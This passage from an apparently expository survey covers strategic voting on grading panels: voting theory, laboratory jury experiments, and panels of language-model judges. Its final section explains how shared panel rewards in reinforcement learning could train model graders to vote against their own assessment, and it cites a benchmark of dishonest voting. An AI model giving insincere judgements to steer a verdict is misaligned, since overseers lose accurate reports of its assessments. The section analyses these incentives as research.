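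The other two can anticipate this and ignore the report. They then accept an answer only when both of them saw "correct". Out of 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, the panel now rejects 190 correct ones and accepts 160 wrong ones. With honest reports, it would have rejected 28 correct ones and accepted 352 wrong ones. All three graders want correct answers accepted and wrong ones rejected, but the loss rises from 394 units to 445 by the standard of the two in the majority and falls from 380 to 350 by the standard of the third.

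The same problem arises in reverse in Laslier and Weibull's earlier example, where one grader needs only one "correct" signal and the other two graders need two, because the first grader would always report "correct". In all these cases, a grader reports dishonestly to try to change the standard of evidence the majority applies.

The quota may matter little once graders can talk freely. Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved in 2007 that, with free communication, all quotas short of unanimity allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes, even if the graders' interests differ. Suppose graders take the vote from an equilibrium under one quota and hold it as a straw vote under another. Everyone then casts a binding vote for the verdict that won the straw vote. If neither verdict requires unanimity, a lone dissenter can't change the result, so nobody gains by dissenting. A grader can still influence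 the straw vote, but the incentives there are the same as in the original equilibrium.

This equivalence concerns what graders could do in some equilibrium, so it does not predict that panels will behave alike under every quota. When graders disagree about the evidence needed, the argument requires some of them to vote for a verdict they oppose, which they will do only because one vote can't change it. A slight preference for honest voting would break that equilibrium. Laslier and Weibull also point out that useless equilibria still exist when graders confer, because graders can report honestly and then all vote for one verdict regardless of the evidence.

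### Voting in turn

If graders vote one after another, later graders see earlier votes, but this need not change how they vote. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved in 2000 that, for identical voters, any equilibrium of the simultaneous vote in which they all use the same strategy remains an equilibrium when they vote in turn, whatever the order.

The reason is that a strategic grader already chooses a vote on the assumption that it will be pivotal. Under a quota of $k$, a vote is pivotal only if exactly $k-1$ of the other graders vote "correct", counting both earlier and later votes. If the others are identical and use one strategy that ignores the voting order, the probability of a particular pattern of votes depends only on the number of "correct" votes in it. Seeing the earlier votes therefore adds nothing to the assumption that the total is $k-1$, and does not change the grader's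 best vote.

For example, suppose nine graders are each 70% accurate whether the answer is correct or wrong, the prior is even, and both kinds of error carry equal losses. The first two vote "correct", but the third saw "wrong". If the third grader were deciding alone, it should now think the answer is 70% likely to be correct. But its vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, which means later "wrong" votes must offset the first two. The other eight votes then cancel out, leaving the third grader's own signal as the only evidence, so it should vote "wrong".

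The result also applies to the twelve graders who must approve unanimously. In the equilibrium described earlier, each approves 81% of the answers that look wrong. If they vote in turn, the twelfth may see eleven approvals and know that their vote is pivotal. In a simultaneous vote, that grader would have voted as if the other eleven had approved, so seeing the approvals gives them no reason to vote differently.

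In models of herding, by contrast, each person wants their own choice to be right and doesn't care about the collective verdict. Suppose the nine graders vote in turn with this aim, and follow their own signal when the evidence is even. If the first two vote "correct", a third who saw "wrong" has two signals for the answer and one against, and so also votes "correct". The third would have voted "correct" after either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from that vote and copies the first two for the same reason, as does everyone after. This is called an information cascade.

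The final majority of these nine graders is right 84.0% of the time, compared with 90.1% if each voted truthfully without seeing the others' votes. Adding more graders can't raise the figure above 84.5%, because two consecutive early errors can determine every later vote. Graders who care only about the panel's verdict have an equilibrium that avoids this loss. Whether voting in turn causes herding therefore depends on the graders' goals as well as on what they can see.

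The condition that the graders are identical matters. Suppose one grader, the expert, is 90% accurate and the other two are 60% accurate, with an even prior and equal losses. When they vote simultaneously, truthful voting is an equilibrium and gives 79.2% accuracy. If the expert votes first, a weaker grader who disagrees is pivotal only if the third grader also disagrees with the expert. The expert's signal favors its answer by 9 to 1, while the two opposing signals together favor theirs by only 2.25 to 1. The weaker grader should therefore side with the expert, which raises the panel's accuracy to 90%.

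Voting in turn can also create new equilibria for identical graders. The three lenient graders could agree that the first votes the opposite of what it saw. If the first vote is "wrong", the other two vote truthfully. If it is "correct", both vote "wrong". Under simple majority, this code accepts an answer exactly when all three saw "correct". It achieves the best possible 83.25%, compared with 82.5% for the best simultaneous equilibrium. Dekel and Piccione's theorem guarantees that the simultaneous equilibria remain equilibria when graders vote in turn, but it doesn't rule out better new ones. A panel would be unlikely to find such a code without agreeing on it beforehand, and if the graders can confer beforehand, a straw vote is simpler.

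### Working for information

When examining an answer takes effort, a grader may leave the work to the others. The benefit of checking depends on how likely the grader's vote is to decide the verdict. Suppose a grader is 70% accurate after checking an answer and can only guess without checking. Suppose also that answers are equally likely to be right or wrong, both errors are equally bad, and the panel uses simple majority. If everyone else checks and votes truthfully, checking raises the chance of a right verdict from 50% to 70% when the others are tied, and makes no difference otherwise.

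| Graders on the panel | Chance that the others split evenly | Panel accuracy gained if this grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 8.4 points |
| 9 | 14% | 2.7 points |
| 15 | 6.2% | 1.2 points |
| 17 | 4.9% | 0.97 points |
| 101 | 0.001% | 0.0003 points |

The rarity of even splits matters when graders must work for their information, though it didn't change which vote was best when they got it without effort. A grader has to make the effort of checking every time, but it helps only when the other graders are evenly split. If a grader dislikes checking as much as a one-point loss in the panel's accuracy, all the graders will check in panels of up to 15, but not in larger ones.

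A high quota can also weaken graders' incentive to check answers. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) summarises Nicola Persico's 2004 result that a rule requiring strong consensus is best only if signals are accurate enough. Under unanimity with twelve truthful graders, each grader is pivotal on 8.6% of correct answers if accuracy is 80%. At 95% accuracy this rises to 57%, so each has much more reason to check.

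Koriyama and Szentes ask how much a group loses by making its committee too large. In their model, each member decides whether to pay a fixed cost $c$ for a signal, and the committee then makes the best decision given all the signals acquired. This leaves out strategic voting to isolate the incentive to gather information. Only the members who gather information bear its cost, although everyone in the wider group benefits equally from a good decision.

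Let $g(m)$ be one person's benefit from an additional signal when the committee already has $m$, and let $c$ be the cost of acquiring a signal. In a committee of $k$ members, everyone acquires a signal if $g(k-1) > c$. As long as this holds, enlarging the committee improves welfare, meaning everyone's benefit from the decision minus the total cost of the signals. Beyond that size, some members acquire a signal with probability below one or not at all. Koriyama and Szentes prove that the best committee is either the largest in which everyone acquires a signal or one member larger.

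Even in a committee of the best size, members gather too little information because each considers only their own benefit. In one of Koriyama and Szentes's examples, the group has 100 people, and each member alone would be right 84% of the time. Acquiring a signal lowers a member's payoff by 0.0001, while a wrong decision lowers everyone's by 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the error. The largest committee in which every member acquires a signal has 11 members, and the best size is 12. If somebody could order members to acquire signals for the whole group's benefit, it would be worth acquiring 20.

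Koriyama and Szentes's main theorem is that every equilibrium in a committee larger than the best size gives higher welfare than a committee two members smaller than the best size. In the example, the group's total expected loss, including the cost of signals, is 6.7 with one member, 0.034 with ten and 0.020 with eleven. A committee of 13 or 100 therefore loses less than 0.034, even in its worst equilibrium. They conclude that choosing the size carefully may be less important than earlier work suggested, and that a large committee can be sensible when nobody knows how informative the signals will be.

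The theorem requires $g(m+1)/g(m)$ to rise with $m$, which means that the value of another signal must fall by a smaller proportion each time. Koriyama and Szentes show that this holds for normally distributed signals if the prior and the losses balance each other, or if the signals are precise enough. The condition also holds for graders who see "correct", "wrong" or nothing, if they are accurate enough when they see something.

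Koriyama and Szentes's theorem gives no guarantee for oversized panels when every signal is simply "correct" or "wrong" and all are equally strong. With an even prior and equal losses, one 70%-accurate signal makes the verdict right 70% of the time. A second signal adds nothing, since it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. A third raises accuracy to 78.4%, and a fourth again adds nothing. A panel of any size therefore has an equilibrium in which only one grader checks, even if checking is free, and its accuracy stays at 70%.

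Oversized panels can also do badly when all graders use the same strategy. Suppose 101 graders each lose one point if they check, and those who don't check toss a coin. In equilibrium, each grader checks about 24% of the time, and the panel is right about 83% of the time. A panel of 15 graders who all check would be right 95% of the time. With more than 255 graders, nobody would check, because even if all the others tossed coins, their votes would tie too rarely to make checking worth a point.

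Letting graders abstain removes the noise from those who haven't checked. In the panel of 101, each grader would then check only about 11% of the time, but the panel would be right about 91% of the time, up from 83% without abstention. It would also do less than half the work, though it would still do worse than a panel of 15.

A large panel can do better if graders can improve their accuracy slightly with almost no effort. Koriyama and Szentes discuss a 2006 model by César Martinelli in which members choose how accurate to become. If the effort required and the extra effort per unit of added accuracy both start at zero, each member of a very large committee does only a little work, but the committee's accuracy still approaches 100%. Koriyama and Szentes object that getting information usually takes some minimum amount of effort. A juror has to sit through the trial even without paying attention,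 and a grader may have to read a long proof before noticing anything useful. Members then can't divide the work into arbitrarily small pieces, and Martinelli's result no longer holds.

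## Do people vote strategically in experiments?

In the standard laboratory jury, one jar holds, say, seven red balls and three blue, and another holds three red and seven blue. The experimenter secretly picks one jar at random. Each subject privately sees one ball from that jar, and the group then votes on which jar it is. Everyone in the group earns the same reward, which is larger if the verdict is right. The jar is the state, and the ball is a signal that is 70% accurate. The experimenter knows which ball each subject saw, so they can count the votes that go against the signal, which nobody can do in a real jury. The results below are in grading terms, with one jar standing for a correct answer and the other for a wrong one.

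### Voting under unanimity

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's claim that strategic voters undermine unanimity. In their unanimity sessions, 48 subjects at the California Institute of Technology voted 15 times in groups of three or six. A right verdict earned each member 50 cents and a wrong one 5 cents. The group accepted only if everyone voted "correct", so theory predicts that members will sometimes vote "correct" after a "wrong" signal. Esponda and Vespa (2012) note in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that subjects did so under unanimity but not under majority rule. The theory predicts this difference, because equally accurate voters have no reason to vote against their signals under simple majority.

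The members of these groups changed after every vote, as they do on trial juries. Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) compared these ad hoc groups with standing groups, which kept the same members for 30 votes and so were more like boards of directors. People who vote together repeatedly might be expected to find a better equilibrium. The new sessions were held at the University of California, Los Angeles, with signals that were right two-thirds of the time and rewards of $1 and 10 cents. The new and earlier sessions involved 222 people in total. The table shows the results when members voted simultaneously, with the equilibrium predictions in brackets.

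| Group | "Correct" votes after a "wrong" signal | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, ad hoc | 36% (31%) | 19% (14%) | 47% (50%) |
| Three, standing | 35% (32%) | 6% (16%) | 39% (46%) |
| Six, ad hoc | 48% (65%) | 3% (19%) | 27% (52%) |
| Six, standing | 52% (66%) | 1% (21%) | 27% (48%) |

The predictions come from the equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. The formula for unanimous panels in the section on whether strategic voting improves verdicts gives the same equilibrium. As predicted, subjects often voted against a "wrong" signal, and did so more in groups of six than in groups of three, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

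The larger groups' verdicts fit the theory much less well. In theory, the share of wrong answers that an ad hoc group accepts rises from 14% to 19% when the group grows from three to six. In the experiment, it fell from 19% to 3%. Moderate differences between predicted and actual individual votes have a large effect because all six members must approve. In equilibrium, each member approves every answer that looks correct and 65% of those that look wrong. Each member therefore approves 76% of wrong answers, and all six approve the same wrong answer 19% of the time. The subjects approved 90% of the answers that looked correct and 48% of those that looked wrong, which amounts to 61% of wrong answers. Six members voting independently at these rates would unanimously approve only 5% of wrong answers.

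Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. But the groups under unanimity also rejected most correct answers, the equivalent of acquitting the guilty. If correct and wrong answers are equally common, the ad hoc groups of six were right 62% of the time, below the predicted rate of about 66%. One member following their own signal would have been right 70% of the time.

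Standing groups had no clear advantage in simultaneous votes. Ali and colleagues report overall accuracy in groups of three as 57% for ad hoc groups and 64% for standing ones, but their figures for the two states imply about 65% for the ad hoc groups, which removes the difference. Members also did not settle on a division of labour, although they had a better equilibrium available, in which two members follow their signals and everyone else always approves. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the differences between treatments were statistically significant, because successive decisions by one group are not independent. The sessions also differed in university, year, software and payment. Individual voting rates were reassuringly similar despite this, but small differences between the groups mean little.

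Ali and colleagues also had some groups vote in turn. Dekel and Piccione proved that the equilibrium of the simultaneous vote is also an equilibrium when members vote in turn, so voting just as before would still be consistent with theory. When all earlier voters had approved, 39% to 44% of subjects who saw "wrong" also approved in groups of three, and 50% to 62% did in groups of six. These rates are similar to or somewhat higher than those in simultaneous votes. But groups of six accepted 13% of wrong answers when voting in turn, compared with 1% to 3% when voting simultaneously. Ali and colleagues suggest that later voters were copying earlier approvals, and report that subjects with contrary signals often did so.

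Strategic voting in the laboratory doesn't seem to depend on one exact design. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* used larger juries and a higher threshold for conviction than earlier experiments. Jurors still voted strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) removed a less realistic feature of the coloured jars, that everybody knows exactly how accurate the signals are. Their subjects had to judge the accuracy for themselves, as graders usually do, and still voted differently under majority and unanimity in the way strategic voters should.

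### Noisy votes

Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the mixture of accurate and inaccurate predictions by a model called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people sometimes fail to choose their best reply, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and everyone takes into account that the others make mistakes too. In the usual version, the probability of voting "correct" is

$$\Pr(\text{"correct"})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}},$$

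where $\Delta$ is the expected gain from voting "correct" instead of "wrong", and $\lambda$ measures how strongly voters respond to gains. If $\lambda$ is zero they toss a coin, and as it grows they approach best replies. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that this model could account for the individual votes and the group verdicts together.

The published voting rates are enough to calculate how much each vote was worth. The table shows this for the ad hoc groups, assuming the other members vote at the average rates observed. Gains are in percentage points of group accuracy.

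| Group and signal | Gain from voting "correct" | Subjects who voted "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Three, saw "correct" | 33 points | 95% |
| Six, saw "correct" | 17 points | 90% |
| Six, saw "wrong" | 2.6 points | 48% |
| Three, saw "wrong" | −2.3 points | 36% |

Subjects voted "correct" more often when the gain was larger, as the noisy model predicts. But for a gain of 2.6 points, the model predicts slightly more than 50% "correct" votes, and the actual figure was slightly less than 50%.

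In the last two rows, a group verdict was worth 45 cents to each member, so a subject who had seen "wrong" stood to gain or lose only about one cent by their choice of vote. Fifteen votes are far too few to notice such a difference. In an equilibrium where voters randomise after a "wrong" signal, they are exactly indifferent between the two votes. We would therefore expect voting rates near the middle of the range from sophisticated voters who are indifferent, but also from people who are unsure and have little reason to think harder.

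Noise alone would not produce the whole pattern. A subject who tossed a coin after every "wrong" signal would vote against it equally often in groups of three and six. But in all four comparisons that Ali and colleagues report, votes against the signal were more common in the larger groups. The subjects were therefore responding to group size, even if they weren't calculating an equilibrium.

### Abstaining, conferring and buying information

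The theory also predicts that uninformed voters will sometimes abstain even when voting is free. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) ran the first laboratory version of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*. Some voters learned the true state and the others knew only the prior, and the experimenters varied the prior and the number of partisans. Uninformed voters often abstained when there were no partisans. When partisans favoured one side, uninformed voters tended to vote for the other, as the model predicts. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that turnout, winning margins and the share of right verdicts closely matched the theory's predictions, though individuals differed and did not compensate fully for the partisans.

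A companion study, *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections*, repeated the experiment with larger electorates and found the same qualitative results. In the treatment with no partisans and a prior of 5/9, 20% of votes in the small elections and 10% in the large ones went to an alternative that uninformed voters had no good reason to support. Verdicts were worse where these mistakes were more common.

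People can abstain without working out what a pivotal vote would imply, though. Those who know nothing about a question may leave it to others out of modesty. Esponda and Vespa cite Morton and Tyran's argument that this delegation is probably a social norm rather than the result of a calculation about pivotal votes. Such a norm can explain why uninformed people abstain, but it doesn't obviously explain why they vote against the side with more partisans.

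Communication changes results more than any of these voting arrangements. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv had groups vote under simple majority, a two-thirds rule or unanimity, with and without discussion. Without discussion, outcomes differed between the rules, broadly as the theory predicts. Discussion reduced these differences and improved verdicts under every rule. Subjects generally revealed their signals, even in treatments where their interests conflicted. The theory predicts less honesty from people who disagree about how much evidence is enough, so this result suggests that people find outright lying less attractive than voting against a signal.

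In *Standing versus Ad Hoc Committees with Costly Information Acquisition*, Seebauer and Großer (2017) found that small committees, both standing and ad hoc, performed poorly on average when members had to decide whether to buy a signal before a compulsory majority vote. Standing committees did even worse and varied more, which they attribute to members' limited feedback about their colleagues' effort. A panel of annotators who never learn whether their colleagues read the answers carefully would have the same problem.

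People also don't seem to decide whether to vote by estimating how likely they are to be pivotal. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017) studied elections in which voting was costly and polls could show subjects which side was ahead. Subjects were more likely to vote when they expected more support for their preferred alternative. A voter interested only in changing the result should be less willing to pay to vote when their side has a comfortable lead. The subjects had competing preferences rather than a shared wish for the right verdict, so the result is only indirect evidence about graders.

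### Do voters reason about being pivotal?

Esponda and Vespa argue that the earlier experiments couldn't settle whether people vote strategically. The experiments tested this together with a second hypothesis, that subjects correctly anticipate how the others vote. If a subject may believe anything about the others, almost any vote could be a best reply. A subject may also vote against their signal for reasons that aren't strategic. Under unanimity, a single objection decides the verdict, and some people may approve just to avoid that responsibility.

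In their own experiment, each subject votes with two computers under simple majority, so subjects don't have to guess how other people will vote. A jar contains ten balls, each red or blue, in known proportions. One ball is selected at random, and its colour is the state. The computers are given the colour. If the ball is red, both vote "red". If it is blue, each independently votes "blue" with a probability that the subject also knows. The subject sees neither the ball nor the computers' votes, and earns $2 if the majority is right.

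The subject should always vote "blue". The computers can disagree only when the ball is blue, so the subject's vote matters only then. Working this out doesn't require calculating any probabilities. Suppose there are six red balls and four blue ones, and each computer recognises a blue ball half the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the results would be as follows.

| Ball and computers' votes | Rounds | Verdict if the subject votes "red" | Verdict if the subject votes "blue" |
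|---|---|---|---|
| Red, both "red" | 600 | right | right |
| Blue, both "red" | 100 | wrong | wrong |
| Blue, one each way | 200 | wrong | right |
| Blue, both "blue" | 100 | right | right |

Somebody deciding alone would choose "red", because the ball is red 60% of the time. But in this panel, always voting "blue" gives the right verdict in 900 rounds, compared with 700 for always voting "red". The computers resemble the lenient graders described earlier, because they vote "red" on every red ball and on some blue ones. The experiment is therefore closer to a simple-majority grading panel that accepts too easily than the coloured-jar juries are.

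*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports that between 50% and 80% of subjects fail to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they get. In an earlier version, from 2012, 79% of subjects who received no feedback were still voting non-strategically after several rounds, compared with 50% of those who received detailed feedback after each round. Hints about when a vote matters did not eliminate the mistake.

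Esponda and Vespa then let new subjects see the computers' votes before casting their own. A subject who saw one "red" and one "blue" vote still had to work out that the ball must be blue, but no longer had to imagine the disagreement. Only 22% failed. The subjects who had succeeded then took part in the simultaneous version, and 79% of them voted non-strategically. Most people could interpret a disagreement when they saw it, but few considered what one would imply before it occurred.

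Dekel and Piccione's theorem applies to people who can already imagine the case where their vote decides the outcome. People who can't may need to see the earlier votes before they can vote strategically.

Stakes may explain part of the contrast between simultaneous and sequential voting. In the example with six red balls, voting "blue" rather than "red" is worth an average of 40 cents a round when votes are simultaneous, because the computers disagree in only one round out of five. When a subject sees the computers disagree, the right vote is worth the full $2. People who make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more would therefore also do better in the sequential version. But 40 cents is much more than the penny at stake in the unanimity experiment, and most subjects still got it wrong. The mistakes also followed patterns, and Esponda and Vespa sort the non-strategic subjects by these patterns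 in their online appendix to show that random error alone can't explain the votes. Some of these subjects weren't voting sincerely either, so a model with only strategic and sincere voters leaves them out.

In a third version of the experiment, the computers' votes carry no evidence about the ball. The subject now wins if at least one of the three votes matches the ball's colour, and the computers follow a rule that they never both vote "blue". Voting "blue" therefore always wins, because at least one computer votes "red". Even so, 65% of subjects failed to use the information in the computers' rule. Subjects seem to have a general difficulty with contingent reasoning, which means working out what to do by supposing that some unobserved event has happened.

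Later work supports this diagnosis. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, revisit several classic laboratory anomalies with the same explanation in mind. The sure-thing principle says that a choice between two options should depend only on the situations where their results differ. A strategic voter applies it by considering only the case where the other votes split evenly. Aina, Amelio and Bruett, in *Contingent Belief Updating*, find that people treat a hypothetical signal as less informative than they should, and that they have more difficulty when signals are asymmetric. The difficulty with asymmetric signals matters for simple-majority panels, because an even split is informative there only if graders recognise one state better than the other.

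Ward's results in *Essays in Experimental Economics* are more encouraging. He changed the basic jury game in several ways, and many subjects continued to vote as if they understood when their vote would matter. In another variation they largely failed to do so, which Ward suggests may be because the other voters' strategies were counterintuitive and hard to draw inferences from. People may therefore be able to reason about a split vote when its meaning is obvious, but not when they first have to work out why the others would vote as they do.

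These results are compatible with the near-equilibrium averages of the jury experiments. Suppose half the members of a group of six always approve and the other half always follow their signals. After a "wrong" signal, 50% of votes will then be "correct", very close to the 48% and 52% that Ali and colleagues report, although no member randomises or thinks about pivotal votes. Fixed habits like these would not explain why votes against the signal increase with group size, but a minority of subjects reasoning strategically would be enough to explain it, even if the rest follow habits or make mistakes that lose them little. An average close to the equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that the typical voter understands the argument about pivotal votes, and the theory may still predict a group's behaviour well when the typical voter doesn't understand it.

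The difference matters to panel designers, however. They can expect members to adjust to a new quota or panel if votes are near equilibrium because members understand their incentives, but votes may stay much the same if they are near equilibrium because of habits and mistakes that barely lower members' payoffs. The unanimity experiments show this risk, since members adjusted only partly to a larger group and its verdicts moved opposite to the predicted direction.

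### From students to professional graders

The experiments don't establish how experienced graders vote. Most of the evidence comes from people in university subject pools doing abstract tasks in sessions of an hour or less. A professional grader may handle thousands of answers and learn which mistakes colleagues usually miss, which could make it clearer what a split vote means. But graders seldom find out whether their vote decided a verdict, and Esponda and Vespa's subjects did much worse without feedback. A grader may also never consider the panel, particularly if the employer just asks whether each answer is correct and pays per item.

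Rewards differ too. Experimenters pay laboratory juries according to the group's verdict, whereas an employer may check annotators' individual votes against known answers, which encourages truthful voting. We therefore can't use experiments with a shared payment to estimate how often graders with other incentives would vote against their own judgement.

Evidence from real panels is hard to interpret. Ali and colleagues consider a field test of the theory "virtually impossible", since its predictions depend on exact values of accuracy, priors and preferences that outsiders can't observe. Juries are the closest case, but they deliberate in private, so researchers don't know what evidence persuaded each juror or how the jury conducted its votes. In public elections, better-informed people are more likely to vote. This fits the swing voter's curse, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation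 that people prefer to vote when they feel confident.

Economists have used judges' public votes to estimate how much information judges have. Matias Iaryczower and Matthew Shum did this for the US Supreme Court in 2012 with a model that allows for both private information and ideological differences. But their method assumes equilibrium voting and infers the justices' information and preferences from the observed votes, so it can't independently test whether justices reason about being pivotal.

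A company that employs graders could run a better test than researchers who study courts. It could use answers whose correctness it already knows, ask each grader for a private opinion before the vote, and vary the quota at random. If graders vote strategically, their votes should differ from their stated opinions under some quotas but not others. Asking for an opinion first might make graders more reluctant to vote against it, so the test should also include a group that only votes.

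## How do panels of language models vote?

A language model on a panel often has no way of knowing that the panel exists. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) showed nine models two sentences and asked each model to say in one word how one sentence related to the other. The prompt did not mention the other eight models or the majority vote that would follow.

A model can't vote strategically with only this information. It would also need the voting rule, some indication of how the others vote, and the goal of getting the panel's verdict right rather than its own answer. Unless the prompt or the model's training supplies these, we should expect the model to report its own assessment.

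Prompt wording can change votes a great deal, though not necessarily in a strategic direction. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a threshold vote in which an individual's interest conflicts with the group's. Eighty-two models answered alone, 20 times for each of two logically equivalent descriptions. They chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one description and 68.8% of answers to the other. The best reply is the same for both descriptions, so models that switch with the wording can't be working it out reliably.

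Strategic voting could make a large difference on some panels of models. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a page from the National University of Singapore, model judges recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but less than 25% of wrong ones. Suppose that three judges recognise 96% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, that their errors are independent, and that half of all answers are correct. A judge that finds an answer correct should be 56% confident in it when deciding alone, but only 21% confident if the other two judges have split. If all three vote truthfully, the panel is right 58% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a single judge. If one always votes "wrong" and the other two vote truthfully, the panel is right 68% of the time.

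### What training would teach

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to vote strategically even if the model never reasons about the panel. The model grades many answers and receives a reward for each vote, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make votes with higher rewards more likely. A developer could reward each grader for its own accuracy or for the panel's. The next section covers rewards for agreeing with other graders. The analysis below is based on the mathematics of this training, not on experiments.

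Suppose every grader receives 1 if the panel's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a given answer, hold all but one grader's votes fixed. Let $x$ be the probability that the remaining grader votes "correct", and let $R_C$ and $R_W$ be its rewards for voting "correct" and "wrong". Its expected reward is $xR_C+(1-x)R_W$, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is $R_C-R_W$. If the other votes split evenly, this grader's vote decides the verdict, and the gradient is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. Otherwise, its vote doesn't change the verdict, and the gradient is zero.

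Now average over all the answers that look correct to the grader. As before, let $s$ be the chance that the others split and $c$ the probability that the answer is correct given the grader's signal and the split. Let $b$ be the probability that it is correct given the signal alone. The average gradients are then

$$\text{shared reward: } s\,(2c-1),\qquad\qquad \text{own accuracy: } 2b-1.$$

The first expression is how much a strategic grader gains by voting "correct" rather than "wrong" if it considers both errors equally bad. The second is the same gain for a grader deciding alone. A shared reward therefore trains graders towards the strategic vote, and a reward for individual accuracy trains them towards the sincere one.

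With the three lenient graders (accuracies 90% and 60%, even prior), the two rewards can push a grader in opposite directions. Of the answers that look correct to a grader, 69% are correct, so a reward for individual accuracy pushes the grader towards approving them all, with an average gradient of $+0.38$. Under a shared reward, the grader's vote matters only on the 27% of these answers where the other two graders split. Of those, 46% are correct, so the average gradient is $-0.023$, a weak push towards rejecting everything that looks correct.

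If the graders are copies of one model, training changes all of them together, and Emmons and colleagues' theorem then implies that a local optimum among shared strategies is an equilibrium. Three lenient copies would learn to approve 98% of the answers that look correct, and nine copies would learn to approve 84%. A model with graded confidence would probably demand more confidence before approving, rather than reject the rest at random. Training for a panel can also make a grader less accurate on its own. If the developer later used one of the nine copies alone, it would be right 71% of the time, compared with 75% before training.

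These are average gradients, and a real training run would be much noisier. When a panel reaches the right verdict by eight votes to one, a simple algorithm reinforces all nine votes, including the mistaken one, and such errors cancel out only over many cases. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the noise by subtracting, for each vote, the reward the group would have received without it. Under majority voting, the difference can be non-zero only if the leading answer is one vote ahead. If the reward is instead the average accuracy of the individual answers, each answer's accuracy always counts.

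Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, reach a similar result by another route. They sample $N$ answers from one model and assume that the right answer wins if at least $k$ samples give it. If each sample is right with probability $p$, their method multiplies the usual reinforcement-learning gradient by

$$N\binom{N-1}{k-1}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

This is $N$ times the probability that a given sample is pivotal, meaning that exactly $k-1$ of the other samples are right.

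Both papers train models to solve problems rather than grade answers, and neither trains separate voters with different information. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested a related weighting for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions. They used a small Mistral model and mathematics problems. With a majority vote over 64 samples, accuracy was 23.9% after ordinary training and between 24.9% and 26.2% for the three weighted versions. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the evidence for a benefit is modest. The results also don't show that a model would learn to vote against its own judgement.

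Developers already train groups of models on shared rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent the same collective reward, without estimating what each contributed. *COSAC* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two rewards. In its experiment, four small Qwen models answered ten science questions in sequence, each seeing the earlier models' outputs. The reward was for individual correctness, a correct consensus, or an equal mixture of the two. When only a correct consensus counted, estimating each agent's contribution gave a final reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a rival method. The experiment compared training methods and didn't measure how often agents departed from their own judgement. No published experiment seems to have trained graders under each of the two rewards and compared their votes, so the derivation's main prediction remains untested.

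A developer who trains a judge on answers with known labels rewards it for its own accuracy. We expect such a judge to vote sincerely, but with the prior of its training set. If half of the training answers were correct but 90% of the answers it later grades are, it may reject more answers than it should.

### Tests of strategic voting by models

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether models can find a dishonest vote that gets them a better result. A model receives a ranking of three to five candidates to treat as its own preferences, the ballots of four other voters, and one of five voting rules. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether any would elect a candidate higher in the model's ranking than the one an honest ballot would elect. Such a ballot exists in 300 of the 600 elections.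 The other 300 test whether a model votes dishonestly when it has nothing to gain.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to give four models each election with four different prompts, for a total of 9,600 responses, but they report no results from language models yet. In their baselines, a voter who picks a valid ballot at random finds a profitable one in 22% of the elections where one exists, and votes dishonestly in 93% of the elections where none does. To show strategic skill, a model would need to find profitable ballots when they exist and vote honestly when they don't.

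*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports votes cast by actual language models. Three copies of a model each represented a different group and were told to get the best payoff for it. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. Under the unanimity rule, a single "no" gave every group its fallback payoff. In a preliminary check, Qwen3-Next-80B cast all 12 pivotal ballots correctly. In the final 60 games, each played with two versions of the proposer's instructions, all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed. On each of the other 83 offers, the representative who stood to lose voted "no".

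These votes required little strategic reasoning. Each voter saw what its group would receive under the offer and the fallback, and voting for the larger payoff could never leave the group worse off, whatever the others did. Proposing was harder because it required anticipating the votes. In each game, the proposer's most profitable plan would have harmed one group, whose representative would veto it, while two other plans benefited everyone. Proposers secured an agreement that benefited everyone in only 6 of the 60 games. When they also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, that number rose to 31.

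Choosing one of the four plans at random would have put a plan that benefited everyone to a vote half the time, so proposers could have done about as well by chance. The models handled their own payoffs perfectly but did poorly when success depended on votes that hadn't happened yet. This resembles Esponda and Vespa's finding that people could interpret a disagreement they had seen but seldom considered one they had to imagine. But the display may have helped simply by marking the acceptable plans with a "3", as Ali points out, so its effect doesn't prove that the proposers began to reason about votes.

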